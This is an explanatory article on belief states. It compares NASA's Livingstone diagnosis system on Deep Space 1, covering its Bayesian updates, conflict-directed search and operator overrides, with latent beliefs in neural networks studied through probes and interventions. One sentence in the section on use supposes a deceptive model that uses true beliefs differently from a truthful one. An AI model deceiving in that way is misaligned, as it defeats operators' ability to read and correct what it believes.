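# Explicit belief states in model-based diagnosis and latent beliefs in learned systems

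## What a belief state is, and what it takes to read and correct one

Software that runs a machine usually has to act on conditions it cannot observe directly. For example, a spacecraft's flight computer might command a camera to switch off, but a moment later the current sensor on the camera's power line still reads 0.3 amps. The switch may have stuck, leaving the camera on, or the camera may be off and the sensor faulty. The software's next step depends on which it believes, because a camera that stays on reduces the power available for everything else, while a faulty sensor may not affect the plan at all.

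Livingstone is a diagnosis program that flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 in May 1999 as part of an autonomous control system called Remote Agent. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) gives an example in which a sensor reads 0.3 amps after a command to turn off a switch. Livingstone concludes that the switch is still on, and the remedy is to send the command again. In flight, engineers simulated both a stuck device and a failed sensor. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, reports that the camera appeared to be stuck on during the 17 May test, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the lost power. On 21 May, when a sensor "failed", Remote Agent correctly traced the problem to the sensor and not the device it was measuring.

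A belief state is a system's estimate of the hidden state of the world, given its observations and actions. Livingstone kept its belief state in named entries that the ground team could read and overrule. A neural network that steers a robot or acts by writing text faces the same sort of uncertainty, and its internal numbers may carry much of the same information, but nobody defined named entries for it. It is therefore much less clear how a person could check or correct what the network has concluded.

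### The estimate and how it changes

The mode of a hardware component is its discrete condition, such as on, off or stuck on. Livingstone's models give each type of component its normal modes, its known failure modes, and an unknown failure mode that is compatible with any behaviour, so the program can diagnose failures that nobody foresaw. An observation is a sensor reading or other input that the system receives, and it may leave the true state undetermined. On Deep Space 1, monitoring software sorted raw readings into coarse classes before passing them to Livingstone, so 0.3 amps became "current is non-zero". A policy maps what a system has observed to what it does next. For example, part of a policy might be "if the current stays up, send the command again". Engineers can write a policy by hand, or a training process can produce one.

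The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the probability of each observation given the state. The system never receives the state, only the history of its actions and observations. In its full form, the belief state is a probability for every possible state, given that history. It is a sufficient statistic, which means that once a system has it, the history adds nothing more to predicting what comes next or choosing the best action.

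Nor does the system have to go back over the whole history each time. When it takes an action *a* and then receives an observation *o*, Bayes' rule turns the old belief *b* into a new one, *b′*:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here *s* is a state that the world may have been in before the action, and *b(s)* is the probability the system assigned to it. *P(s′ | s, a)* is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to a new state *s′*. The sum over every *s* gives the predicted probability of *s′* before the new observation comes in. *P(o | s′)* is the probability of receiving *o* if *s′* is the true state, so states that make the observation more likely gain probability relative to the others. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing each result by the total of all the results gives probabilities that add up to one.

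This example applies the rule to the camera, using invented numbers. The system starts out certain that the camera is on and everything is healthy. After the command to turn the camera off, it assigns a probability of 97 per cent to "off as intended", 2 per cent to a stuck switch and 1 per cent to a newly broken current sensor. If the camera is off as intended, the current sensor gives a false non-zero reading once in a thousand times; in the other two states, the reading is always non-zero. A second sensor, which reports the position of the switch, then reads "off". It would do so only 5 per cent of the time if the switch were stuck, but always does in the other two states.

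| State | After the command | After "current is non-zero" | After "switch is off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera off, sensors sound | 97% | 3% | 8% |
| Switch stuck, camera on | 2% | 65% | 8% |
| Camera off, current sensor faulty | 1% | 32% | 84% |

After the second reading, a different explanation is the most likely one, and a system that had kept only its best guess after the first reading would already have dropped it. Livingstone searches for the most likely combinations of modes that fit the commands and the observations, rather than filling in a whole table like this one.

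### Explicit and latent beliefs

An explicit belief state stores the estimate in named variables that people defined and can read directly. Anyone who knows Livingstone's model of a switch knows what the value "stuck on" means.

A latent belief is information about the world that a network carries in its activations or weights and uses without having a named variable for it. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, and weights are the numbers fixed by training. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) contrast SOAR, an older model of cognition that stores and manipulates explicit symbols, with language models, which represent information as vectors (lists of numbers). A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and then revises the vectors layer by layer based on the surrounding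 text. In their example, the vector for "bat" might at first carry features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The model can use these features even though no entry in the vector is labeled "animal".

People can sometimes supply the labels by watching a number, say the 512th, until they work out what it stands for. Keller and Eisenmann, for example, point to artificial neurons that activate for specific concepts. But this method isn't guaranteed to work. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under standard assumptions, if two language models give identical outputs, then an invertible affine map (a linear change of coordinates plus a shift) carries the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. The same computation can therefore be expressed in any number of coordinate systems,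 and a single coordinate need not mean anything by itself.

A latent belief can represent uncertainty. Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict what an agent would see as it moved around a square room, seeing only the small patch around it. They then fitted a separate classifier to read the agent's position and orientation from the network's internal state. Early in the episode they show, the classifier's prediction was spread over many cells of the room. When the top wall came into view at step 32, the prediction narrowed to three neighbouring states, then to one about 20 steps later. A Bayesian update would behave in roughly the same way, though nobody had given the network the formula.

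### Probes and control tasks

The classifier in that experiment is a probe: a small classifier or regression that someone trains to predict a fact about the world from a network's activations. Guo and colleagues used a small neural network for the purpose, but linear probes are especially common. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear probe as

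$$y \sim \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where *h* is the vector of activations, *A* is a matrix with one row of weights for each possible answer, and *b* is a constant for each answer (it has nothing to do with the belief *b* above). The product gives every answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. A probe for the camera switch could have three rows: on, off and stuck on.

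To train the classifier, the experimenter runs the network on many inputs with known answers, records *h* for each, and adjusts *A* and *b* in small steps to make the correct answers more probable. The network's weights stay fixed. Guo and colleagues let no training signal flow from their classifier back into the network, because that signal could have added the information the classifier later found. After training, the experimenter tests the classifier on new inputs.

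High accuracy on fresh inputs may still reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed. If the activations preserve the input without loss, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this effect. Their leading example was part-of-speech tagging from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the real task's 45 tags and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

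A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra tenth of a point came with much more capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy. Using selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer of a network appears to hold the information. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2 to 96.6, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0.

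Two papers criticize control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that assigning each word one fixed random tag removes ambiguity, which may make the task rather trivial and unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the premise that control accuracy depends only on the probe. In its experiments, replacing the trained model with a random one substantially lowered control accuracy under all three probing methods, so the representation must have contributed too. This is a good reason not to treat selectivity as a clean measurement of the probe. The worry that motivated control tasks remains, however, and researchers still use them, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

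### From decoding to use

Control tasks help distinguish what a network has encoded from what a probe has learned, but they don't show whether the network uses the information. Suppose a network has two activations, *h₁* and *h₂*, and its output equals *h₁*. If *h₂* is 1 whenever the switch is stuck and 0 otherwise, a probe can read the state of the switch from *h₂* without error, even though changing *h₂* would not affect the output. Real networks have plenty of room for such unused information. Guo and colleagues' agent is a mild example. Its network held a good estimate of where the agent was, but the agent moved at random, so the estimate did not influence its moves.

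The remedy is an intervention, in which the experimenter changes activations during a run and checks whether the behaviour changes accordingly. With a linear probe, the experimenter can subtract the probe's row for "stuck on" from its row for "off" and add a large enough multiple of the difference to *h*. The probe then favours "off" over "stuck on", and the network computes the rest of the run from the altered vector. In the toy network, editing *h₂* would change the probe's reading and nothing else. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives an example from grammar in which the edit should affect behaviour. After the word "People", a language model will probably rank "are" above "is". If the experimenter edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, and the model uses that representation, "is" should rank higher.

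However, the edit has to change the output in the expected way. A large enough edit will disrupt almost any computation, so a drop in performance may only show damage. An edit that cleanly replaces "is" with "are" in the output is much harder to explain as damage.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state of a language model should meet before anyone calls it a belief, each of them a matter of degree:

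- Accuracy: the decoded answers are mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the answers respect logic and probability, and survive rewording and combination with other sentences.
- Uniformity: one way of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model tends to draw on the state, in the role a belief would play, when it computes its output.

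No single standard is enough. A probe can be accurate without tracking truth, because on any test set of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online, and the probe may have picked up one of those instead. This has been a recurring problem in attempts to build truth probes. Coherence is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as "this is true". Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is largely for the interpreter's convenience. A network might track the truth in a different way for each subject, and its estimates would then be real but very hard to extract.

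Use is probably the standard that matters most to anyone who wants to correct a model, but it is hard to test. When the choice is between "are" and "is", researchers know in advance what the model should output. With a belief, the output also depends on other things. A truthful model and a deceptive one would both perform better with more true beliefs, but they would use those beliefs quite differently. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has an internal state that meets all four standards.

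### What an operator may want

There is little question that Livingstone's estimate is used, because engineers connected it to the program that issues commands. They still had to decide what people on the ground should be able to do with it. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes how Remote Agent grew from a prototype for full autonomy into a system that operators could inspect and correct. That account and the distinctions above give five things operators would want, which are also a fair standard for learned systems.

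For an operator to read the estimate correctly, a term such as "stuck on" has to mean the same thing to the operator as it does in the machine's own workings. Livingstone's modes easily meet this requirement because people defined them. A probe's labels are also human words, but they come from whoever trained the probe, and the network's own categories may be different.

The operator also wants to see rival explanations. Given "stuck switch 65 per cent, faulty sensor 32 per cent", the operator should check another sensor before concluding that the camera is lost. An operator told only "switch stuck on" would not know to do this.

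Someone who doubts a verdict will want to see the particular command and readings that led to it. In the design that Pell and colleagues describe, Remote Agent could send down logs of its diagnostic analyses along with the raw engineering data. The output of a probe on a learned model doesn't include a record of the evidence behind it.

Correcting a belief state also requires a way to overwrite the estimate. Ground operators sometimes have information that the spacecraft's software lacks, for example that a sensor is faulty, so Remote Agent's designers provided a message that replaces the system's own estimate of a device's mode. The nearest equivalents for a network are editing its activations, training it further, or stating the correction in its input. It is not clear that any of these replaces the old estimate rather than adding a new one alongside it.

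Finally, the operator wants to know that behaviour follows the overwritten value. Even on Deep Space 1, this was not automatic. If operators on the ground declared a failed device healthy, the current plan did not change, and the device was considered again only at the next round of planning, unless they forced a new plan. If the device was still broken, Remote Agent would try it, repeat the diagnosis and declare it failed again. But operators could predict both outcomes from the design. With a learned network, an edit may change the probe's reading without changing the network's action, and so far operators can find out only by testing the edit.

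## How Livingstone worked out the state of the hardware

Operators on Deep Space 1 could predict how Livingstone would respond to a correction because its estimates came from a model that engineers had written by hand. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes the design, using the main engine system of Cassini, NASA's mission to Saturn, as an example. Helium pressure pushes fuel and oxidizer through a network of valves to Cassini's two main engines. If the engine in use overheats and loses thrust, the flight software has to work out what has failed and open a path to the other engine.

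Livingstone has to work out the state of the hardware with few sensors, because each one adds weight. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) write in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* that the sensors are also no more reliable than the hardware they measure, and often less so. Livingstone therefore uses model-based diagnosis, which finds the component modes that, according to a model of the device, are consistent with the commands sent and the observations received.

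Traditionally, programmers think through the possible failures before launch and write a response to each. But the number of combinations of failures grows exponentially with the number of things that can go wrong, so programmers usually simplify, for example by assuming that only one thing fails at a time. With Livingstone, engineers described each type of component once and how the components connect, and the program worked out the combinations.

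### A component as a small state machine

Williams and Nayak model a valve driver, the electronics that relay commands to a valve, with three variables. The first is the driver's mode, which is on, off, resettable (it has failed, but a reset will fix it) or failed for good. The second, *cmdin*, is the incoming command, which may be for the driver (on, off or reset) or for its valve (open or close), and is "none" if there isn't one. The third, *cmdout*, is what the driver passes to the valve, which is open, close or none.

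Some of the formulas describe what the driver does within a mode. A driver that is on passes "open" and "close" through to the valve and otherwise outputs nothing. A driver that is off always outputs nothing. Part of this, in logical notation, is

$$\text{mode} = \text{on} \Rightarrow (\text{cmdin} = \text{open} \Rightarrow \text{cmdout} = \text{open})$$

where ⇒ means "implies". Other formulas describe how the mode changes from one step to the next when nothing goes wrong:

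| Mode now | Command | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| On or off | On | On |
| On or off | Off | Off |
| Anything but failed | Reset | On |
| Resettable | Anything but reset | Resettable |
| Failed | Anything | Failed |

These make up the driver's nominal transition. The driver also has a failure transition, which can take it from any mode to "failed", whatever the command. Muscettola and colleagues model an intermittent fault with a slightly more detailed driver, which can go from "on" to "resettable" and may recover without a command.

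Every formula is written in propositional logic, combining statements of the form "this variable has this value", and each variable has a short, fixed list of possible values. Researchers had traditionally described diagnosis in first-order logic, which can express general laws about all objects of a kind. But a program that reasons in first-order logic may never reach an answer, and when an engine loses thrust, the diagnosis must be ready within seconds. Williams and Nayak therefore gave up the ability to express such general laws in exchange for speed.

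Components share a variable wherever a wire or pipe joins them, so the driver's *cmdout* is also the valve's incoming command. *Specifying a valve transition system*, a slide from a University of Washington computer science course, models a valve in the same style. The valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Flow is positive, negative or zero, and pressure is high, low or nominal. Pressure and flow are the same on both sides of an open valve, and a closed valve has no flow. The formulas for "stuck open" and "open" are identical, so one set of readings can't distinguish them, and the difference appears only after a command to close the valve.

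Livingstone's monitors supplied labels like these in place of raw numbers. Muscettola and colleagues reported that the labels worked well on Deep Space 1, mostly as deviations from a nominal value, although critics had argued that such coarse descriptions were too general for practical use. They also saw an advantage over detailed equations. If the hardware designers switched to a more powerful thruster, "nominal thrust" meant a different number of newtons, but the model stayed the same. The engineers could therefore write the diagnosis model while others were still designing the hardware.

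The models for the flight had more modes than the valve driver. Bernard and colleagues list the modes of a power switch as on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. A current sensor had only two modes: nominal, in which the reported value equalled the real one, and unknown, in which the model did not restrict the reported value.

In the 1996 model, the valve driver's "failed" mode is close to an "unknown" mode, which the driver lacks. None of the published formulas restricts what a failed driver outputs, so it could send the valve any command or none.

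### From a command to a diagnosis

Suppose the valve driver is on, there is pressure upstream, and Remote Agent's executive (the part that carries out plans) sends the command to open the valve. Livingstone also observes the command. It uses its previous estimate and the nominal transitions to predict that the valve will be open and have flow through it, then compares this prediction with the labels from the monitors. If the flow is labeled positive, the predicted modes become the new estimate, and Livingstone confirms to the executive that the command worked.

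If the monitor reports zero flow, some component has not followed its nominal transition. The driver may have failed and passed nothing on, the valve may have stuck closed, or the flow sensor may be broken. Each is a candidate, meaning a combination of component modes that would explain the observations. Livingstone can also consider candidates in which several components fail in the same step.

To choose between candidates, Livingstone needs to know how probable each transition is. The engineers supplied those probabilities as part of the model. If *τ* is a combination of transitions, one for each component, and *O* is the set of observations that follow, Bayes' rule gives

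$$P(\tau \mid O) \propto P(O \mid \tau)\,P(\tau)$$

*P(τ)* is the probability of the combination before accounting for the readings. If components fail independently, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual transitions. *P(O | τ)* is the probability of the readings if that combination occurred. The logical model determines this probability in two cases. It is 0 if the combination contradicts the readings, which rules out the candidate, and 1 if the combination implies them, which leaves the candidate's weight unchanged.

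Between these extremes, the combination is consistent with the readings but doesn't imply them. Williams and Nayak concede that the probability is then difficult to estimate and that estimating it needs more research. They also assume, for simplicity, that the probability of a transition doesn't depend on the current state. This is a strong assumption, because it means a main engine is as likely to fail while idle as while firing.

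Livingstone tracks only a few likely histories and extends each with the likely transitions, instead of doing the full belief update described in the previous section. It can therefore lose the true explanation if that explanation looks improbable at first.

Livingstone uses a second shortcut in its logic. It checks which rules definitely apply, given all the information it has, and adds their consequences. To describe the next state exactly, it would have to go through every state the spacecraft might currently be in, one at a time. Williams and Nayak show that the shortcut's result includes every state that could follow, though it may also include some that could not.

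### The camera switch, worked through

The camera from the previous section is simple enough to work through in full, again with invented probabilities, which differ from the earlier ones. After a command to turn the camera off, the switch sticks on with probability 0.01. The current sensor fails independently of the switch, with probability 0.002, and a failed sensor always indicates that current is flowing. After the command, the monitor reports that the current is non-zero.

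| Candidate | Probability before the reading | Predicted current reading | Probability after "non-zero" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off, sensor sound | 0.98802 | Zero | 0 |
| Switch stuck on, sensor sound | 0.00998 | Non-zero | 0.833 |
| Switch off, sensor failed | 0.00198 | Non-zero | 0.165 |
| Switch stuck on, sensor failed | 0.00002 | Non-zero | 0.002 |

The reading contradicts the candidate in which everything worked, so that candidate's probability drops from almost 99 per cent to zero. The other three all imply the reading, so they keep their weights, and dividing each by their total of 0.01198 gives the last column. "Switch stuck" gets about 0.83 and "sensor failed" about 0.17. Leaving aside the tiny chance that both failed, this is the ratio of 0.01 to 0.002. The reading shows that something failed, but the switch is more likely to have failed than the sensor only because the engineers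 gave it a higher prior probability of failing.

The result also depends on how the engineers describe a broken sensor. The current sensors on Deep Space 1 had no "stuck on" mode, only the unknown mode, in which any reading is possible. If a sensor in that mode gave a non-zero reading half the time, the weight of "sensor failed" would be halved, and the split would change from 83 and 17 per cent to about 91 and 9. The logical model does not specify this probability of one half. Williams and Nayak had no good method for this in-between case.

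### Why one conflict rules out many candidates

With two components, the program can try all four candidates, but a whole spacecraft has far too many to try. Newmaap, the simulated spacecraft on which Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone, had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10⁴³ combinations.

Livingstone therefore uses conflict-directed best-first search. "Best-first" means that it tests candidates in order of probability, starting with the most probable. A conflict is a partial combination that cannot be true, given the model and the readings, whatever the remaining components are doing. The search goes as follows:

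1. Put the most probable candidate on an agenda, a list that stays sorted by probability.
2. Take the top candidate off the agenda and check it against the model and the readings.
3. If it is consistent, keep it as an explanation, and add to the agenda its neighbours, which are the candidates that differ from it in one component and are no more probable.
4. If it is inconsistent, find a conflict that accounts for the failure, and add only those neighbours that do not contain the conflict.
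5. Repeat until there are enough explanations or the agenda is empty.

In the camera example, the first candidate is that everything worked. This contradicts the observations, and the conflict is "the switch turned off and the current sensor is sound". If the same switch and sensor were on a spacecraft with 78 other components, each with three possible transitions, this conflict would rule out every candidate in which the switch turned off and the sensor is sound, whatever the other 78 components did. That is 3⁷⁸, or about 10³⁷, candidates that the program doesn't have to check one by one.

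It also keeps the search from testing failures that are likely but irrelevant. Suppose a thruster valve has a 5 per cent chance of sticking. A search ordered by probability alone would next test "the thruster valve stuck and everything else worked". But that candidate still contains the conflict, so it never reaches the agenda, and the search goes straight to the switch and the sensor.

Each failed candidate may add another conflict. Suppose a second sensor reports that the camera switch is in the "off" position, and that this sensor has a probability of 0.001 of sticking at "off". After the first conflict, Livingstone tries "switch stuck on", which now fails too, because a working position sensor would read "on". The new conflict is "the switch is stuck on and the position sensor is working". The next candidate on the agenda, "current sensor failed", has a probability of about 0.002 and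 fits both readings. The switch can still be stuck on only if the position sensor is also broken, and that combination has a probability of about 0.00001. After testing only a handful of candidates, Livingstone assigns more than 99 per cent of the probability to a failed current sensor.

The consistency check produces the conflicts with almost no extra computation. Livingstone uses unit propagation, a simple form of inference that draws a conclusion whenever a formula leaves only one possibility. From "switch off" it derives "no current", and from "sensor sound" and "no current" it derives "the reading is zero". It also records which assumptions each conclusion depends on. When the derived reading of zero contradicts the monitor's "non-zero", the program traces this back to the two assumptions behind it, which form the conflict.

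Unit propagation can miss a contradiction that appears only after reasoning through several alternatives, so in principle Livingstone could accept an impossible candidate. Muscettola and colleagues judged unit propagation good enough for their models, which have few or no feedback loops, with a few extra formulas added where necessary.

Two refinements reduce the computation. For each candidate the 1996 program takes off the agenda, it adds at most two new ones, so the agenda can't grow longer than the number of candidates already checked. Since neighbouring candidates differ in only one component, most of the conclusions drawn for one also hold for the next. A later version of Livingstone keeps those conclusions by adding the new candidate's assumptions before removing the old ones, so it doesn't have to derive them again. Early experiments with ideas of this kind ran about ten times faster.

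Williams and Nayak state that even with these shortcuts, the search produces every consistent candidate in decreasing order of probability if it runs long enough. Livingstone uses the same search to find repairs, but it looks for the lowest-cost commands that will restore what the executive asked for, rather than the most probable failures. *Markov models*, another slide from the University of Washington course, assigns a cost of 1 to resetting a valve driver and 2 each to turning it off and turning it on. Livingstone would therefore try resetting a driver in the resettable mode before switching it off and on again.

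### The Newmaap simulation

Engineers at JPL designed Newmaap as a scaled-down Cassini to test the whole autonomous system, including Livingstone. The test scenario was based on the hardest phase of Cassini's mission, when the spacecraft had to enter orbit around Saturn within a one-hour window, even if some part failed. Livingstone's model of the spacecraft had 3,424 propositions and 11,101 clauses. A proposition is a single statement, such as "this valve is closed", and a clause is a statement that at least one of a list of propositions (or their negations) is true.

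There were seven failure scenarios. In each, Livingstone had to identify the failure and then find commands to recover from it.

| Task | Candidates checked | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the failure | 4 to 16 | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| Finding a recovery | 4 to 20 | 1.6 to 6.1 |

The times are for a Sparc 5, a workstation of the period. The small number of candidates Livingstone tested is more remarkable than its speed. If every component could switch to any of its other modes, there would be about 200 ways for one component to depart from what Livingstone predicted, and nearly 20,000 ways for two to do so at once. Livingstone never tested more than 16 combinations before finding its explanations. In the scenario "ME hot", presumably an overheating main engine, it tested six in 2.4 seconds.

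The search usually ended with two explanations, and in one scenario three, that the readings could not distinguish, so better reasoning would not have helped. Williams and Nayak attribute the ambiguity to the limited number of sensors on Newmaap, which they say is typical of spacecraft.

The complete system got the simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn within the hour, despite half a dozen or more failures, some of them unplanned bugs in the simulator. This is good evidence that the method could cope with surprises, at least in simulation. But the published figures are mainly about speed. Williams and Nayak list how many candidates Livingstone checked and accepted, and how long it took, but not how often it ranked the true failure first.

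They also tested the diagnosis on ten standard digital circuits, with 20 random faults in each. Each component could be working, stuck at 1, stuck at 0 or unknown. The largest circuit had 3,512 components, giving more than 10,000 possible single faults, but Livingstone checked only 71 candidates. This took 61.5 seconds on a Sparc 2, an older machine. The circuit that took longest to diagnose was only about half that size, but required 140 candidates and 113.3 seconds, which would be a long delay in a spacecraft emergency.

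Williams and Nayak described these results as comparable to those of the best existing programs, which stored their conclusions in a different way that used more memory. Two years later, Muscettola and colleagues still thought the two approaches were about equally fast, but acknowledged that nobody had compared them precisely.

### A vocabulary fixed in advance

Livingstone's final output is a list of components with a mode for each. People can read it because engineers named the modes and wrote down what each implies before the program ran. However intricate the search is, the list stays readable, because the search only selects from those modes and can't change what they mean.

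Muscettola and colleagues saw a practical advantage in keeping the models separate from the search when dealing with the spacecraft engineers, whose most frequent question was how they could be sure the software would behave as intended. Those engineers knew the hardware and were responsible for certifying it. The separation let them check the models without first becoming experts in artificial intelligence. The software still needed testing, and Muscettola and colleagues acknowledged in the same paper that software with full control over such a wide range of situations is much harder to validate.

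Livingstone's belief state can include only what its fixed vocabulary can describe. Often this limit does no harm. A switch may be stuck because its driver has failed or because too much current has welded it shut, as Bernard and colleagues point out, but if the readings and the remedy are the same, the program doesn't need to distinguish between them. Similarly, in one flight test a thruster valve was stuck, and Livingstone could only narrow it down to one of two valves. The spacecraft could compensate for either by changing to the same control mode, so the recovery did not have to wait for a more exact diagnosis.

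The unknown mode covers failures that nobody foresaw. It fits any readings, so the engineers had to give it a low probability to stop it from becoming the diagnosis every time. In the circuit tests, Williams and Nayak set the probability of a component entering it at 0.002, against 0.099 for the stuck modes. Livingstone would therefore normally diagnose "unknown" only when the named failures did not fit the readings, or fitted only in a very unlikely combination.

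A diagnosis of "unknown" is still useful, because the operator then knows which component to distrust and the software can look for a way to work without it. But the diagnosis doesn't identify what has gone wrong. For example, a current sensor that always read twice the true value would be easy to correct for if anyone knew about the error. Livingstone could only classify that sensor as nominal or unknown, and since the monitors reduced its readings to coarse labels, the error might never have shown up.

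The unknown mode also belongs to a particular component. If a short circuit joined two wires that were separate in the model, the model would have no entry for the short circuit itself, so Livingstone would have to attribute the fault to the components at either end.

Bernard and colleagues write that Livingstone's models always include an unknown failure mode, but their list of Deep Space 1's components has an exception. The three power buses, which distribute electricity to the rest of the spacecraft, had only the nominal mode, because the team considered a bus failure too unlikely and too fatal to be worth diagnosing. This was probably sensible, but if a bus had failed, Livingstone would have had to attribute the missing current to faults in the switches and sensors around it. The operators would have been able to read the diagnosis, but it would have listed the wrong components.

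## How operators of Deep Space 1 could read and overrule the diagnosis

Livingstone made its list of modes for other software to use. The 1995 prototype of Remote Agent was meant to work without help from Earth, so its designers had not worked out what it should send to operators or accept from them. Pell and colleagues describe what the designers added after they began working with Deep Space 1's operators, who wanted to monitor the spacecraft at whatever level of detail they chose and to correct the software's estimate of the hardware's state when they had better information. Pell and colleagues warn that the flight experiment implemented only a subset of the resulting design, so a message in their paper may never have been sent to the spacecraft.

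### From Livingstone to the planner

Livingstone reported its estimate of each device's state to the executive, which stored it in a database. A task that needed the camera switch to stay on would lock the switch's entry. Bernard and colleagues explain that if the estimate changed to "off", the executive updated the database, interrupted the tasks that relied on the lock, and tried to turn the switch back on, either on its own or with commands that Livingstone suggested. A new diagnosis could therefore change the spacecraft's behaviour without changing the plan.

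The planner received the estimate less often and in less detail. Each plan covered one period, called a horizon, which lasted a few hours during an encounter with an asteroid or planet and several days while cruising. Before each horizon ended, the executive requested the next plan and described the spacecraft's expected state at the start of that plan. This included the health of large units such as the camera and the thrusters, but the planner did not need most of Livingstone's finer distinctions. If the camera was stuck on, for example, the planner needed the information that it could not turn the camera off, so that it could find the extra power elsewhere, perhaps by rescheduling activities or turning off low-priority devices.

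If a device failed and every attempted recovery failed too, the executive discarded the plan before the end of the horizon, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and requested a new plan. On Deep Space 1, the planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce one.

### What the ground could see

In the design Pell and colleagues describe, operators chose how much of the diagnosis to receive. The spacecraft sorted its data into memory buffers, and a priority table determined which buffers it sent to Earth first. Early in a mission, when the spacecraft was close and data rates were high, the table could give equal priority to raw engineering data and to Remote Agent's own records, including its plans and the logs of Livingstone's analyses. Once operators trusted the software, they could put the logs and summaries first and receive the raw data only as time permitted. In quiet periods, they could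 choose to receive only a short report that all was well.

The design also covered the days between scheduled contacts, typically a week apart. The spacecraft would continuously broadcast one of four tones, which a cheap antenna on the ground could pick up. On-board software chose the tone by comparing the health reports from Livingstone and the executive with a table of faults. The tones meant roughly that all was normal, that the spacecraft had something interesting but not urgent to report, that it needed attention soon, or that it needed contact immediately. The tone reduced the belief state to two bits, enough for operators to decide whether to look further.

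During the 1999 experiment, Remote Agent's telemetry included the current diagnosis for every device that Livingstone monitored, along with the progress of the plan and of the planner. The telemetry averaged ten bits per second, about 0.25% of the roughly 4,000 bits per second that the spacecraft could send at the time (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*).

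The diagnosis needed so little data partly because the ground team ran its own copy of Livingstone. The spacecraft sent only the independent variables of the model, and the copy worked out the rest. A display tool called Stanley then drew the result as a diagram of the spacecraft's hardware:

| Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Blue | Working, powered off |
| Green | Working, powered on |
| Yellow | Failed, recoverable |
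| Purple | Failed, degraded |
| Red | Failed permanently |

Operators could open a component to see its parts, or click on it for a history of its changes. When Livingstone detected a fault, an alert appeared, and clicking on it opened the diagram at the right place. Since Stanley took its states from the same model that Livingstone used on board, operators could expect "stuck on" to mean the same thing on the screen as in the flight computer.

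An operator who doubted a diagnosis could use a plainer tool called PacketView to look for the command and the monitor reading that came before it. PacketView listed the telemetry packets one per line, including the messages among Remote Agent's components and between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software. Remote Agent also wrote a log of about one megabyte, which the team could retrieve afterwards.

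Operators had less help in seeing rival explanations. Livingstone tracked several candidates, but the telemetry gave a current diagnosis for each device, and Stanley's colours did not represent probabilities. Bernard and colleagues' paper gives "possibly-stuck-closed" as an example of a valve's reported state, so operators could at least learn that a diagnosis was in doubt. But neither that paper nor Pell and colleagues' paper describes a display that ranked the candidates or showed how close the top two were in likelihood. An operator who saw a red camera switch would have had to work out from the readings that a broken sensor was nearly as likely.

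Operators on the ground could also be wrong about the spacecraft when the estimate on board was right. Most messages reported only what had changed, so operators often needed the earlier messages to understand a new one. PacketView marked missing packets. ExecView, which displayed the plan's progress, could not handle gaps, and during the flight it led to some false conclusions about what the executive was doing.

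### Two messages for overruling the software

Shortly before the flight, Dorais, Kurien and Rajan wrote in *Remote Agent Demonstration* that Remote Agent would accept "advice on health of the spacecraft" from mission controllers. Advice suits an autonomous spacecraft better than direct commands because operators don't know exactly what it is doing when their message arrives, and a command may interfere with an activity they didn't know about. Pell and colleagues considered forcing the spacecraft into a known state before each command, but this would interrupt everything else. If operators supply information instead, the software can take account of it when it next needs to, though the operators give up some control.

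The design gives operators two messages for overruling the diagnosis. MI_HEALTH_UPDATE goes to Livingstone and replaces its diagnosis of a device. EXEC_POLICY_UPDATE goes to the executive and marks a device as usable or unusable, regardless of Livingstone's diagnosis.

| | MI_HEALTH_UPDATE | EXEC_POLICY_UPDATE |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The diagnosis | What the planner may use |
| Possible values | Any status the model defines for the device | Usable or unusable |
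| Can it revive a device that Remote Agent has declared failed? | Yes | No |
| When it affects plans | At the next plan request, or at once if it declares a device failed while in use | At the next plan request |

Pell and colleagues use the example of a data recorder that shows signs of wearing out to illustrate the need for a policy message. The recorder still works, but the operators want to save it for an important observation. They can declare it unusable for routine science, then usable again when the observation is due. Livingstone's diagnosis can correctly remain "healthy" throughout.

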